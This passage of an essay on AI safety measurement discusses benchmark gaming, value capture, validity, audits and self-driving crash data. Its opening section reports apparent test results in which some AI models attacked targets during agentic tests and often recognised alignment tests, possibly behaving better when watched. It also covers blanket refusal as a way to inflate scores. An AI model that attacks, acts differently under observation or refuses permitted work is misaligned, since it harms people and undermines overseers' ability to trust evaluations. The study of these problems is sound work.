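| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
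| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both got a perfect result, but GPT-5.5 refrained from attacking mostly because it found no workable way to do it. It might do worse if attacking were easier or if it were more capable.

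The Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often, but they also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, one that checks whether a model stays within its limits. Mythos 5 considered this in only 2% of runs, although it identified the test's purpose correctly 45% of the time when asked afterwards. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell how much of the drop in attacks came from better alignment and how much from recognising the test.

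GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. If it attacked because it thought nobody could be hurt, its 32% attack rate may overstate what it would do on the real internet.

### From a test score to ordinary use

Suppose a model passes 98 of 100 tests. Its reasoning shows that it recognised 40 of them as tests, and both failures were among the other 60. If recognition made no difference, the model should pass about 98% of similar requests in ordinary use. If it passed those 40 only because it recognised them, it should pass about 58%. Suppose its successor passes 99 tests and recognises 80, with its one failure among the other 20. Its pass rate in ordinary use could then be anywhere from about 19% to 99%. The successor scores higher, but we can infer less from its score about how it will behave.

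The tester cannot solve this by discarding the tests that the model recognised. Those are likely to be the most artificial or blatant requests, so the remaining tests are a different sample. The model may also have passed some of the remaining tests because it recognised them without writing that down. The person-fit check for sandbagging would often miss a model that was more cautious throughout the test.

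The experiments help reduce the uncertainty about simple refusals. Feng's and Knecht's results suggest that written remarks about a test have little effect on refusal or on answers in the open models they studied, so a high refusal score may not be mostly due to models recognizing the test. The uncertainty is greater for agents on long tasks. Opus 5.5 made no attack in 300 runs, which would put its true rate below about 1% if the runs were independent, but that bound applies only to situations the model is as likely to take for a test as those runs. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often wrote that it was being tested.

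Testers usually learn more from a failure than from a pass. If a model misbehaves even though it suspects an alignment test, testers have little reason to expect it to behave better when it suspects nothing. A failure is harder to interpret when the model thought its targets were simulated, but it still counts against the model because that belief can be wrong, as it was when Mythos 5 reached that conclusion about a real person. Models can make the same mistake outside tests. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that the company's models appeared to believe they were in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic, where the work was real.

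## Whether a safety score comes to define safety

The contractors in Texarkana treated the test score as the whole goal, but their critics could still distinguish it from what the pupils had learned. Some scholars make the stronger claim that a measure can replace its goal so completely that nobody notices a difference between them. That would be harder to fix than an inaccurate score, because testers can improve a score that fails to predict harm only if somebody still thinks it should predict harm.

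### Descriptions that change the people described

The philosopher Ian Hacking used the term "looping effect" for one way a classification can alter its subject. People, unlike bacteria, can learn how experts classify them and may behave differently as a result. The experts then revise their description, and people react to the new one. One of Hacking's examples was multiple personality, which psychiatrists rarely diagnosed before about 1970. In the essay *Making Up People* (2006), he recalled that the first patients in the new wave of diagnoses had two or three personalities each, and that within a decade the average was 17. Doctors who expected more personalities may also have found more, so the figures do not show how much the patients themselves changed.

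A language model falls between a bacterium, which cannot react to how people classify it, and a patient, who can. Its training data include what people write about AI, and Højmark's team showed that invented documents about graders can change how a model behaves. More often, the classification affects the model through its developer, who learns that testers have classed it as unsafe and trains it until they no longer do.

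### Law schools and their rankings

The most thorough evidence comes from American law schools, which the magazine *U.S. News & World Report* ranks every year. For their book *Engines of Anxiety*, the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder did more than 200 interviews with deans, other staff and students, and read applicants' online discussions.

The philosopher Nguyen (2024) retells their main findings in *Value Capture*. Law schools used to have different missions, such as research, corporate law or serving neglected communities. Applicants read about the schools, visited them and had to think about what they wanted from a legal career. The ranking formula did not count helping neglected communities, so schools with that mission fell in the rankings and quickly lost applicants and donations. Most schools eventually gave up their original missions and reorganised admissions and teaching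 around the formula.

In the years that Espeland and Sauder studied, 40% of a school's score came from surveys that asked academics and lawyers to rate its reputation. Few of them can have known much about most of the nearly 200 schools, so many probably relied on the previous ranking. The ranking could therefore help create the reputations it measured, since a school might be rated poorly partly because it had ranked low the year before.

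Organisations often satisfy outside demands on paper and carry on as before. *The discipline of rankings*, by Sauder and Espeland, uses the French philosopher Michel Foucault's ideas to explain why law schools could not do this with rankings. Foucault argued that people who are constantly watched and compared with a norm start to discipline themselves. The paper argues that the rankings changed how people saw legal education, partly by coercion and partly by seduction.

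The staff still saw the gap, however. Espeland and Sauder report in *Rating the Rankings* (2009) that most educators criticised the methods and resented the influence of rankings but could not safely ignore them. Some schools reported almost any job as a success for their graduates until *U.S. News* and the American Bar Association tightened the rules so that work in a beauty salon no longer counted the same as work in a law firm. Sauder, interviewed for GSRA's *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), an article about the book, called this "a continual game" in which every improvement to the measure leads people to look for new tricks. A dean who reports a salon job as a legal career knows the difference, so gaming is evidence that the number has distorted behaviour but also that the people gaming it still have the original goal in mind.

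In November 2022 Yale Law School, which had always come first, stopped participating in the *U.S. News* rankings. It complained, among other things, that the formula penalised schools for supporting careers in public service. Dozens of schools followed. *U.S. News* changed its formula but kept ranking them from public data, so the schools remained in the ranking even though they could describe what it left out.

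Applicants fit the stronger claim better. Nguyen thinks that administrators faced perverse incentives, which can change what people do without changing what they value, whereas most of the applicants seemed to want the "best" school and used the ranking to decide which one that was. The evidence is only suggestive. Applicants who discuss rankings online may care about them more than others do, and since employers also look at rankings, a student who only wants a good job has reason to follow them. A student who chose the higher-ranked school even though a lower-ranked one was better for the career they wanted would be a clearer case.

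### When a metric takes charge

Nguyen calls what happened to the applicants value capture. It has three parts:

1. A person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming.
2. Their surroundings, often an institution, offer a simplified version of those values, such as a score.
3. That version comes to dominate their decisions without their adapting it to their own circumstances.

Nguyen's opening example is a couple who spoiled a long European holiday trying to reach their daily step counts. They would not go to the opera because it involved too little walking. Using a step counter need not be value capture. Someone who wants to be healthier can aim for a number of steps, check after a few months whether it has helped, and drop the target if it has not.

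Groups can also be captured by a metric. The United Nations' Human Development Index ranks countries by quality of life. The committee that produced it warned that the ranking was a gross simplification, but governments became intensely interested in moving up, even with no concrete reward for doing so.

After a metric takes over, people sometimes describe their values differently. In other cases, which Nguyen calls application capture, they describe their values as before but use the metric whenever they judge whether they are living up to them. An academic may sincerely care about truth and still count citations to decide which of her papers succeeded. Similarly, a safety team could sincerely say that it wants to protect the public while settling every practical question by a benchmark. Its public statements would not reveal this, so an outsider would have to find out whether the team ever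 acts on a danger that the benchmark misses.

Nguyen objects to value capture mainly because people and small groups flourish when they adjust their values in light of experience. Institutions cannot allow this, because a number is useful to them only if it means the same thing everywhere. This argument does not carry over well to AI safety. A developer that adapts the definition of safety to its own circumstances is worrying, and outsiders often want a fixed standard because the company cannot change it. The warning about failing to check the metric against its purpose still applies.

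The political scientist Peter Dahler-Larsen studies how such numbers change the activities they measure. The abstract of Dahler-Larsen (2014), in *Constitutive Effects of Performance Indicators*, criticises the usual talk of "unintended consequences" because it assumes that we know what somebody intended. The essay by Dahler-Larsen (2015), in *The Evaluation Society*, looks for constitutive effects in five places:

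- The content of the work: teachers choose topics that are on the test.
- Its timing: managers express quality as speed, because speed is easy to measure.
- People's roles: satisfaction surveys encourage students to act as consumers.
- The general picture of the activity: international school tests make education look like a competition between countries.
- Other sources of knowledge: an indicator alters the evidence on which it relies.

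Denmark distributed some research money using a points system for publications, and only peer-reviewed work could earn points. Editors began to invite contributions to their books by promising points and hinting that the review would go well. The system depended on peer review to tell good work from bad, but it gave editors and authors a reason to make the review a formality. Something similar could happen in AI if buyers relied on private certificates and auditors came to rely on benchmark scores that were meant to be one piece of evidence among several.

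These examples show how widely a measure can affect an activity. They are weaker evidence that people stop seeing what the measure leaves out, since Dahler-Larsen and his colleagues noticed the omissions.

### An attribute that the test can get wrong

The main opposing view comes from the theory of psychological testing. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) argues that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. A thermometer meets both conditions because temperature exists and changes in it move the mercury. Most theorists of educational testing had come to think of validity instead as how well the evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a score.

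Borsboom holds that agreement cannot make a test valid. A score can change what people mean by a word, but it doesn't change the thing the word used to refer to. If every regulator had come to call a Volkswagen clean because it passed in the laboratory, its exhaust would still have damaged people's lungs.

The condition that the attribute must exist also causes trouble for anyone who believes in a single safety score. There are two ways to connect an attribute with a set of test results x₁, x₂ and so on:

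- Reflective: xᵢ = λᵢθ + eᵢ
- Formative: C = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

In the reflective model, an attribute θ already exists and influences every test result, where λᵢ is the strength of its influence on test i and eᵢ is error. In the formative model, C is a weighted sum of the results, with weights w that somebody chooses. If a tester drops one test, θ stays the same, but C becomes a different quantity.

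Borsboom (2006) gives an example of researchers confusing the two. Psychologists who apply principal component analysis to personality tests often find five components, and some have described these as biological tendencies that cause behaviour. But the analysis only calculates weighted totals of the test scores, so it cannot by itself justify that claim.

HELM Safety's average is also a formative total. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used factor analysis and found at least two separate dimensions behind safety benchmarks, so there may be no single θ for such an average to measure. The realist can insist that a model's tendency to help someone build a bomb is a real property that a test can mismeasure, but that doesn't support the idea that "overall safety" is a further property which the average reveals.

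Johnson (2026) takes nearly the opposite position in the doctoral thesis *Measuring the Machine*, arguing that benchmarks "shape what models appear to be". In one experiment in May 2022, LaMDA, a Google model, received almost the same question about family worded with "important", "not important" and "unimportant", and its answers diverged. If the model had no settled attitude to family, the question partly produced the attitude it seemed to reveal. Borsboom's first condition would then fail, and no score for that attitude could be valid. But the experiment did discover a fact about the model, which was its sensitivity to wording. Some of what AI systems do also has effects that don't depend on the choice of question, since malicious code does the same damage however testers classify the agent that sent it.

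### Goals that a standard helps to make

The opposing view is less convincing for some goals. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls contrasted gambling with a criminal trial. If people freely make a series of fair bets, any final distribution of money is fair, because only the procedure determines whether it is fair. In a trial, the defendant either committed the crime or did not, and a court that follows every rule can still convict an innocent person.

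Fairness in AI is partly like the bets, because somebody has to choose what counts as equal treatment. Suppose a hiring tool recommends 80% of suitable applicants and 20% of unsuitable ones, and these rates are the same for two groups of 100. In the first group 50 people are suitable, so the tool recommends 40 of them and 10 others, and 80% of its recommendations are correct. In the second group 20 are suitable, so it recommends 16 of them and 16 others, and only 50% are correct. The tool treats the groups equally if fairness means equal recommendation rates for suitable and unsuitable applicants, but not if it means that recommendations are equally likely to be correct. An imperfect tool generally cannot satisfy both measures when the groups have different shares of suitable applicants. A standard that picks one measure helps to settle what employers owe to applicants rather than discovering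 which measure is truly fair, and people can still argue that the other would have been a better choice.

The kinds of AI safety that testers combine in one score differ in how much the standard settles.

| Kind of safety | What a standard can settle | What could prove a good score wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Not helping with weapons or cyberattacks | How much risk is acceptable | Deaths, injuries or break-ins |
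| Agents that stay within their limits | What an agent has permission to do | Records of what agents do in ordinary work |
| Not discriminating | Which comparison between groups matters | Real error rates, for the chosen comparison |
| Not reproducing protected text | Which copying is lawful | A court's ruling |
| Not producing offensive language | Where offence begins | Mainly other people's judgement of the same text |
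| Conforming to "socialist core values" | Nearly everything | Mainly a decision by the Chinese authorities |

Even for physical dangers, calling an AI system "safe enough" combines a fact, the chance of a disaster, with a decision by regulators about what chance to accept. An aggregate score can blur this distinction by counting other concerns alongside physical danger, such as copyright in HarmBench and political conformity in the Chinese standard.

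Events can correct a false belief about danger only if they happen often enough. Hospitals and car insurers had thousands of deaths to compare with their measures. A model with a 1% chance each year of contributing to a catastrophe has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one, and a model with a 0.1% chance each year has about a 99% chance. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore hardly help anyone tell the two models apart. The danger exists independently of the score, but until a disaster occurs, people may have little to go on except the score and other indirect evidence.

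### Four signs that a score has become the definition

If a safety score had replaced its goal, we should expect to see four things:

- Regulators and courts treat a pass as proof of safety.
- Developers train their models towards the score.
- Budgets follow it.
- Critics can no longer put an objection into words unless they use the score's own terms.

The law has not made a safety score the definition of safety. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and tells the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026), a philosophical paper on the power of AI benchmarks, overstates this when it says that the Act requires benchmarking for these qualities and that the benchmarking determines whether a system may enter the market. The Act does presume that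 a provider following official European technical standards has met the requirements they cover, which could give a passing score considerable weight. But if a system complies with the Act and still presents a risk, national authorities must require the company to remove the risk. China's fixed pass marks come closer to a legal definition of safety, but its 2023 rules still hold a company responsible for what its chatbot generates after registration.

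There is much more evidence that developers train towards scores. The coaching of Chinese chatbots is one example, and Branford and Kraft give others from benchmarks of general ability. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, admitted that the company had "fudged" results for Llama 4 "a little bit" by using different models for different benchmarks. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, and had only a verbal agreement not to train on it. These cases concern distortion more than replacement, because people who fudge a result know that it ought to be different.

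In their example of offensive language, the score comes closer to replacing what it was meant to measure. Researchers using the popular benchmark RealToxicityPrompts score replies with Perspective API, an automated service that rates how toxic a text is. Many adopted its ratings as the accepted standard, despite known biases, and built them into larger sets of tests. In much of this research, a reply counted as toxic in practice if the service rated it highly. The service's operators are about to shut it down, so researchers will have to decide again what they want to measure. There is also less outside evidence to contradict a test for offensive language than there is for most other goals.

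It is harder to establish whether safety budgets follow scores. Branford and Kraft argue that leaderboards influence researchers' work, prestige and investment, and that work which leaderboards do not reward suffers. Most popular benchmarks test only English, for instance, so a company gains little by collecting data in other languages. If its safety tests are also in English, dangerous replies in Swahili will not lower its score or attract money to fix them. This account of incentives is plausible, but the paper has no figures on what companies spend on safety. The link is more direct in insurance, where the company behind the AIUC-1 certificate also arranges cover for AI agents.

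Money may also go to raising scores rather than to keeping them meaningful. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, compare the best level of spending on a benchmark's validity with what a private producer would choose. The producer stops when

α × (value to society of the next dollar) = 1

where α is the share of that value it can keep. Society would do best to continue until the value itself fell to one dollar. If the total value grows with the square root of spending, the producer spends α² of the best amount, so one that keeps half the value spends only a quarter of what it should. The result follows from the assumptions, and the real α is unknown.

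The fourth sign matters most for the stronger claim, because a goal that critics can still describe has not disappeared. Dahler-Larsen explains how critics might lose the ability to describe it. Evaluators use words such as "quality", which nobody wants to oppose. At one conference, a lecturer objected to scoring researchers by their publications, and the speaker replied that scores matched reputations well, so good researchers had nothing to fear. This implied that the lecturer was a poor researcher. To escape that suspicion, critics would first need high scores, which would give them less reason to object. Branford and Kraft similarly argue that researchers who want a different idea of progress have to show it on a recognised benchmark, and that the public has to take scores on trust.

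Criticism is still common in AI safety, and some of the sharpest comes from people who make or use the tests. HELM Safety's creators have stated its limits, and METR criticised Anthropic's risk report without needing a rival score. Branford and Kraft themselves cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks by Bean and colleagues (2025), which found that more than half used a contested definition or none at all. OpenAI also stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and published evidence that leading models had already seen material from it.

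Regulators are slower to replace their measures. China's 2025 standard kept the main pass marks from a February 2024 technical document. The European Union has gone further with cars, and since 2017 has required new models to pass an emissions test on the road as well as in the laboratory.

Criticism does not necessarily reduce a score's influence. Branford and Kraft observe that growing awareness of the flaws has not made benchmarks less important, partly because nobody has a better alternative. Esposito and Zhang describe a cycle in which models exhaust one benchmark and researchers build another. No single test therefore keeps its authority for long, but companies and the public still judge AI by whichever test is current. The people who know these tests best are much like the law-school deans, who could explain what was wrong with the rankings but still had to act on them. Buyers who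 see only a grade may be more like the applicants.

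## How to keep a safety measure informative under pressure

Regulators and buyers who need some measure of AI safety cannot ignore scores, but they can decide how to test, how much should depend on the result and what else to check. Each of these decisions addresses a particular way of raising a score without making a model safer, and each has its own weaknesses.

### Opposed tests

A tester can stop a developer from gaining by blanket refusal if they add a second test of harmless requests and require the model to pass both. Models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often. TAIRC's *Measuring Refusal Quality Without Rewarding Blanket Refusals* reports a rank correlation of 0.878 between the two in a study of 25 models on OR-Bench.

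A simple model shows why passing both is harder. Suppose a chatbot gives every request a suspicion score and refuses those above a cut-off. Harmless requests score 0 on average and harmful ones 2, and both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. To refuse 95% of harmful requests, the developer must set the cut-off at 0.36, but the chatbot then also refuses 36% of harmless ones. Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. To refuse 95% of harmful requests and no more than 5% of harmless ones, as the Chinese standard requires, the averages must be at least 3.3 apart, so the chatbot has to get better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

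The two results must not be averaged. TAIRC recommends a hard limit on seriously harmful help and a separate limit on wrongful refusals. Graders also have to check whether an answer is useful, or a model could pass the refusal test with vague replies that neither refuse nor help. Even with that check, a developer may correct only the wrongful refusals that the test covers, as may have happened with the classic tests.

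### Secret and changing questions

Keeping test questions secret prevents a developer from training its model on them, and replacing them regularly limits the damage when they leak. But outsiders cannot check secret questions for mistakes, and a tester who sends them through the developer's own service reveals them to the developer. Secrecy also doesn't stop a model from recognising a test by its style. New questions may differ in difficulty from the old ones, so testers have to run both sets side by side.

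Good new questions can be expensive. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* describes a company that was asked to build a harder cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a test with 50 of them could cost $2.5 million to $5 million. Each question would also lose its value once the software's maker fixed the flaw.

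### A public test that survived reuse

Secrecy is not always necessary. ImageNet is a public collection of labelled photographs, and for most of the 2010s researchers compared image-recognition programs on the same 50,000 test pictures. If they had gradually fitted their programs to those pictures, the newest programs should have lost most of their advantage over older programs when tested on new pictures. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by collecting new photographs with a procedure close to the original one.

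Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the programs kept nearly the same order. Each extra point on the old pictures came with about 1.1 extra points on the new ones, which is the opposite of what overfitting would produce. The new pictures seem to have been slightly harder, since the drop disappeared when the team chose pictures whose labels more people had agreed on.

The size of the test helps explain this. For a program that is right 75% of the time, the standard error on a test of 50,000 pictures is 0.19 points. If researchers tried a million equally good programs, the highest score would be only about one point above the true accuracy. On a safety test of 200 requests with a true pass rate of 80%, the standard error is 2.8 points, and the highest score among just 1,000 equally good models would be about nine points above the true pass rate.

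The computer scientist Moritz Hardt has studied why model rankings often hold up when scores do not. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built *ImageNot*, a dataset as large as ImageNet but with very different content, and trained well-known model designs on it from scratch. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Language models are harder to compare because developers choose their own training data, and some train their models more than others on the kinds of task a benchmark contains. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proposes giving every model the same training on those kinds of task before testing it. In later work with 61 models and 24 benchmarks, Hardt and colleagues found that this made the benchmarks' rankings agree much more closely.

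This remedy suits tests of ability better than tests of safety, because practice would change the ordinary behaviour that a safety tester wants to observe. The ImageNet result is also more useful to a buyer, who needs a ranking, than to a regulator who sets a pass mark. A program that scored 75% on the old pictures would have passed a 70% threshold and then failed it on the new ones, although nobody had cheated.

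### Random audits

English hospitals could bring in extra staff while officials were measuring waiting times because they knew when that would be. Unannounced checks prevent this kind of preparation, and they also make false records riskier. Suppose an organisation gains G from a false figure and pays a penalty F if an audit exposes it. Cheating does not pay if

p × F > G

where p is the chance of exposure. If auditors check one record in 20 and recognise every false one, the penalty must be more than 20 times the gain.

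Experimental evidence suggests that a higher chance of an audit can reduce misconduct. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), the economist Benjamin Olken studied more than 600 road projects in Indonesian villages. Some villages learned that government auditors would definitely check their project, while the usual chance was about 4%. Olken's engineers estimated what each road should have cost, and the share of spending they could not account for was eight percentage points lower in the villages that expected an audit. But more relatives of project officials got jobs on the roads in those villages, so some of the misconduct probably moved to where the auditors were not looking.

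For a chatbot, an auditor could grade a random sample of real conversations. This would avoid the problem of models that recognise tests. It would require strict privacy protections and some assurance that the developer had handed over complete records. It would also usually miss rare failures. If one conversation in 100,000 goes dangerously wrong, a sample of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of including one. Auditors therefore also need targeted checks, for instance on models that person-fit statistics have flagged.

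### Giving a manipulable score less weight

Another way to discourage gaming is to make less depend on the score. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, analyse a decision-maker, such as a bank setting interest rates, who wants to know a quality η but sees only a score x that people can manipulate:

x = η + mβγ

Here γ is a person's ability to game the score, m is how easy the score is to manipulate, and β is the weight the bank gives the score. A larger β makes gaming more rewarding, so the score depends more on γ and is less informative about η.

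Suppose the best weight for a bank to put on a score would be 1 if nobody gamed it. A naive bank uses that weight, borrowers respond, and the score becomes less reliable. The bank then recalculates the best weight from the new data, and borrowers adjust again. The process may settle at 0.7, the best weight given how borrowers behave under it. Frankel and Kartik prove that the bank would do better with an even lower weight, such as 0.6.

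The benefit is easy to calculate in a special case. If η has variance 1 and is independent of γ, and m² times the variance of γ is 0.875, the process settles at β = 0.7. For a given β, the bank's average squared error is then (1 − β)² + 0.875β⁴.

| Weight on the score | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 (ignore it) | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.27 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 |
| 1 (ignore the gaming) | 0.88 |

A weight of 0.7 already fits the data, so lowering it slightly barely worsens the fit and reduces gaming enough to be worthwhile. Most of the improvement in this example comes from allowing for gaming at all, and the last step adds only about 9%.

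That step is also hard to keep to. Once the weight is 0.6, people game less, and the best weight for the resulting data is about 0.76. If a bank then raises the weight, the gaming returns. Competition may force banks to raise it anyway, because a bank that uses its data less fully loses business to the others.

A pass mark does nearly the opposite of what this analysis recommends, since a single extra correct answer can decide whether a product goes on sale. A regulator could soften this by allowing a somewhat wider release for a better score, or by treating the score as one piece of evidence among several. But the analysis assumes that gaming is pure waste and that some people are better at it than others. If everyone gamed equally, the regulator could subtract the inflation. If the work that raises a score also makes a model safer, a lower weight discourages useful work too. A field experiment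 in Kenya by Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) gives the approach some practical support, since rules that accounted for manipulation did better than rules that ignored it.

### Counting harm after release: self-driving cars

Outcome data can show whether a good score goes with less harm. For example, California collected a weak measure of self-driving car safety for years, while crash reports and mileage made a better one possible.

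The weak measure was the disengagement. Under the old rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, companies testing cars on public roads had to report each time the self-driving mode switched off because the technology had failed or because safety required it. The Robot Report notes that each company judged for itself whether safety had required a test driver to take over. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, reported 124 disengagements for 2016. Waymo calculated that only nine of them would have ended with the car hitting something if the driver had done nothing, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*.

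A company could improve its disengagement figures by testing on easier roads. It could also tell its drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make the tests more dangerous. An honest company that began testing in heavy rain would look worse. Disengagements at the developer Nuro rose from 103 in 2024 to 244 in 2025, and Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, treated the rise as a bad sign for Nuro's planned robotaxi. The cars may have got worse, but they may also have driven further or in harder conditions.

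The reports also left out cars in commercial service, which mattered most to the public. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* notes that reported test mileage fell from 9.1 million in 2023 to 4.5 million in 2024, probably because Waymo was moving from testing to service.

In 2026 California replaced its disengagement reports, which the Department of Motor Vehicles' *Final Statement of Reasons* says gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies must instead report takeovers that follow a malfunction or loss of performance serious enough to make the system unreliable. Commenters had asked for this category so that companies wouldn't have to report routine takeovers, but companies must still judge what caused each one. Companies must also report hard braking, immobilised cars and miles travelled, according to Automotive Fleet,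 and these require less judgement. Since 1 July police have also been able to issue notices for traffic violations, which Inside Global Tech says companies must answer within 72 hours.

Crash rates depend less on a company's opinion of its own car, because federal rules define which crashes it must report. Waymo publishes a comparison of its cars with human drivers, covering 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026.

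| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag inflates | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo calculated these figures itself, and they depend on its choices. For instance, it raises the human injury rate to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that drivers do not report to the police. Without that adjustment, the first difference would be about 74%, which is still large.

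The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the organisation behind the crash ratings. In *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger started with 1,692 federal records from 2021 to 2024 on cars from several companies and removed duplicates, incidents off public roads and other irrelevant cases. They read the remaining 736 reports to identify crashes for which a reasonable person would have called the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas. In San Francisco the rate was only 35% lower, while Waymo's own figures show 90% fewer injury crashes there. The two comparisons cover different years and kinds of crash, so they do not contradict each other, but they show how much the size of the advantage depends on the method.

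Rates based on very few events are much less certain than rates based on many. Waymo's 95% reduction in serious crashes reflects about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. If the human figure is exact, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%. A New York report found that Waymo's rate of serious crashes was 1.5 times that of the city's ride-hail drivers. Miller (2026), in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, objects that one-third of the evidence was a single crash in San Francisco, in which a Tesla doing 98 miles an hour hit a line of stopped cars, one of which bumped an empty Waymo. If the report counted three crashes, random variation alone would make any true ratio from 0.3 to 4.4 plausible. The report does have a point that professional drivers may be a fairer standard than all drivers, including drunk ones.

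Deaths are rarer still. American drivers have roughly 1.1 per 100 million miles, or about three over Waymo's total mileage. Even a record of no deaths would barely show that Waymo did better, and the San Francisco crash killed someone in another car. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman estimated that at its deployment rate then, Waymo would need about 20 years without a death to prove that it causes no more deaths per mile than the average driver. That period shortens as the fleet grows.

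Even a sound crash rate leaves things out. Waymo's comparison excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car contributed to them, because police data on human drivers leave out vehicles that weren't touched. It also combines miles driven with many versions of the software, which Bryan Reimer of MIT objects to in Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). And its figures for human drivers exclude freeways.

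On 11 November 2026 the California DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard". Three cars had driven into an active construction zone on Route 101, and another had tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic. Nobody was hurt, so a regulator that relied only on injury rates would have had to wait for an injury before it could detect the danger. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that similar incidents in May had already led to a recall and software changes. The ban lasts until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem.

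Raw counts can mislead in the other direction. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, while the rate per mile fell. Other companies publish too little mileage data for anyone to calculate their rates. The federal reporting threshold also rose in June 2025, so a fall in reports since then may not mean fewer crashes. Chatbots are harder to monitor than cars, because most of the harm they contribute to never enters a public record and developers do not publish a count of conversations by subject.

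### Evaluators the developer does not control

A tester who depends on the developer for money or access has a reason to be lenient. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on this problem in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. Auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as a legal one, and the factories they audited then polluted less. The researchers made all these changes together, so the experiment does not show which mattered most.

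Outside testers of AI mostly work under conditions closer to the old system. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, so testers have to "stay on their good side". Some testers get only days with a model before its release, and they often share a single, capped connection.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes replacing these arrangements with regular audits, in which independent experts would check developers' claims about safety and security using confidential information, including training records and interviews with staff. It defines four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second gives them more access and covers the whole company, and the fourth would let them rule out significant deception.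 The paper recommends the first level for all frontier developers and the second, as a near-term goal, for the most advanced. The two highest levels are not yet feasible, so an audit could not rule out a well-hidden equivalent of Volkswagen's software.

The plan aims to protect auditors' independence through disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and the companies they audit. It also proposes a body to inspect the auditors. It doesn't settle who should pay auditors, but it recommends research into alternatives to payment by the audited company. The Gujarat experiment suggests that the question of who pays deserves priority. Several contributors to the plan work for organisations that test or insure AI systems and could gain business from it.

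### Expiry dates, and whether decay is inevitable

A measure can stay in use long after it stops being informative, because people have built rules and habits around it. Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to state the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one of those assumptions fails, for example after a major change to the model.

In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco propose that every major evaluation should expire unless independent reviewers confirm that it still tracks what it was designed to measure. The reviewers would look for four warning signs: a sudden rise to near-perfect scores, shrinking differences between the leading systems, gains on the test without gains in the real world, and test questions in training data. They would also ask why a test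 had failed before replacing it. The proposal calls for several evaluators with different incentives, and for sets of separate measures instead of a single combined score.

The first two signs are ambiguous, because scores also bunch near the top when every product has improved, as happened when carmakers strengthened their cars for a crash test. Expiry also has drawbacks. A new measure breaks year-to-year comparisons unless testers run the old and new versions side by side for a time, and a company that does badly on a test has a reason to argue that the test is out of date.

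Theory does not require AI benchmarks to decay, though Gasser and colleagues defend expiry dates partly by claiming that it does. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's analysis, a score can stay correlated with its goal however strictly people select on it, if its errors are of the right kind. The historical claim is also too strong, because ImageNet still ranked programs correctly after years of competition, and cars with good side-crash ratings did protect their drivers better. Gasser and colleagues also write that all metrics decay under "sufficient" optimisation pressure, a claim that is almost impossible to test because whenever a metric survives, someone can say the pressure was too weak.

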